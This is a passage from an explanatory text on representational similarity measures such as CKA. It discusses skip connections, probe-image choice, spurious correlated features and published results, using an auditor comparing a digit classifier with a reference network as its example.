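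Skip connections cause a similar problem. They add a block's input to its output, so each block changes the activations only partly. Suppose every block adds an unrelated pattern with a tenth of the original input's variance. CKA between that input and the output is then 1/1.1, or 0.91, after one block and still 0.5 after ten. If the tester records the added pattern before the block adds its input, CKA with the input is close to zero. A network without skip connections doesn't carry its input forward like this, so its layers may differ more from each other even if it is just as accurate. Skip connections can also make distant layers more alike than nearby ones, so Klabunde and colleagues had to allow for them in ReSi's test of layer order.

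*Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional layers and the deconvolutional layers that turn activations back into images. Its remedy is to interpret only how the score varies in such comparisons, not its absolute level.

The auditor could find out what scores are normal for the candidate's design. If five accurate digit classifiers of that design score between 0.40 and 0.50 against the reference, then 0.45 is an ordinary score for an accurate network of that design, even if copies of the reference's own design score 0.90. A score of 0.25 would be unusual enough to investigate. Without these comparison scores, the auditor can't tell whether a low score indicates a worse network or just a different design from the reference's.

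### Probe images that hide a difference

The choice of probe images matters most when the auditor wants to know how the candidate will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity on ordinary inputs can predict this. One of their collections consisted of 100 BERTs trained with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on misleading pairs, which share many words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

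The researchers computed all distances on ordinary inputs and used the network that did best on the unfamiliar inputs as the reference. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and loss of accuracy, averaged over layers and, for the image classifiers, also over 19 kinds of corruption.

| Networks | Unfamiliar inputs | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTs with different fine-tuning seeds | Misleading pairs with shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
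| BERTs with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same BERTs | Pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14 image classifiers | Noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The first row gives the proposal some support, because similarity on ordinary sentences predicted accuracy on very different sentences moderately well. But the relation nearly disappeared in the last two rows, and the image classifiers are the models most like the auditor's digit reader. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the unfamiliar inputs varied less in these collections, which would make any relation harder to detect. Averaging over layers could also have hidden a single informative layer.

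Part of the problem is that two clues may always occur together in the probe images, like the cats' ears and tails in Jones's example. Suppose every 7 in the developer's training data comes from a branch that prints its cheques on grey paper, and every 1 comes from a branch that uses white paper. One neuron in the reference responds to the shape of the digit, and one in the candidate responds to the colour of the paper. If the two hundred probe photographs follow the same pattern, the two neurons have a correlation of 1, and comparing these neurons alone gives a CKA of 1. If instead half of the 7s and half of the 1s in the photographs are on grey paper, both values drop to 0.

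ReSi uses this principle in its shortcut test. It trains some networks on images with planted marks that give away the label, then puts random marks on the probe images. These marks no longer match the labels, so networks that rely on the marks respond differently from those that don't. This is probably why so many measures separated the groups perfectly for ResNet18. If the marks on the probe images had matched the labels, the groups would have been much harder to tell apart.

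A few unusual photographs are not enough to reveal the difference. If two of the 200 digits are on the wrong colour of paper, CKA is still 0.96. If 20 are, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.8 and CKA is 0.64. The auditor worried about barred sevens should therefore photograph many of them or score them separately. A separate score brings back the problem of small probe sets. Without the correction, two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 9.8 would have an expected CKA of about 0.32 on 20 photographs.
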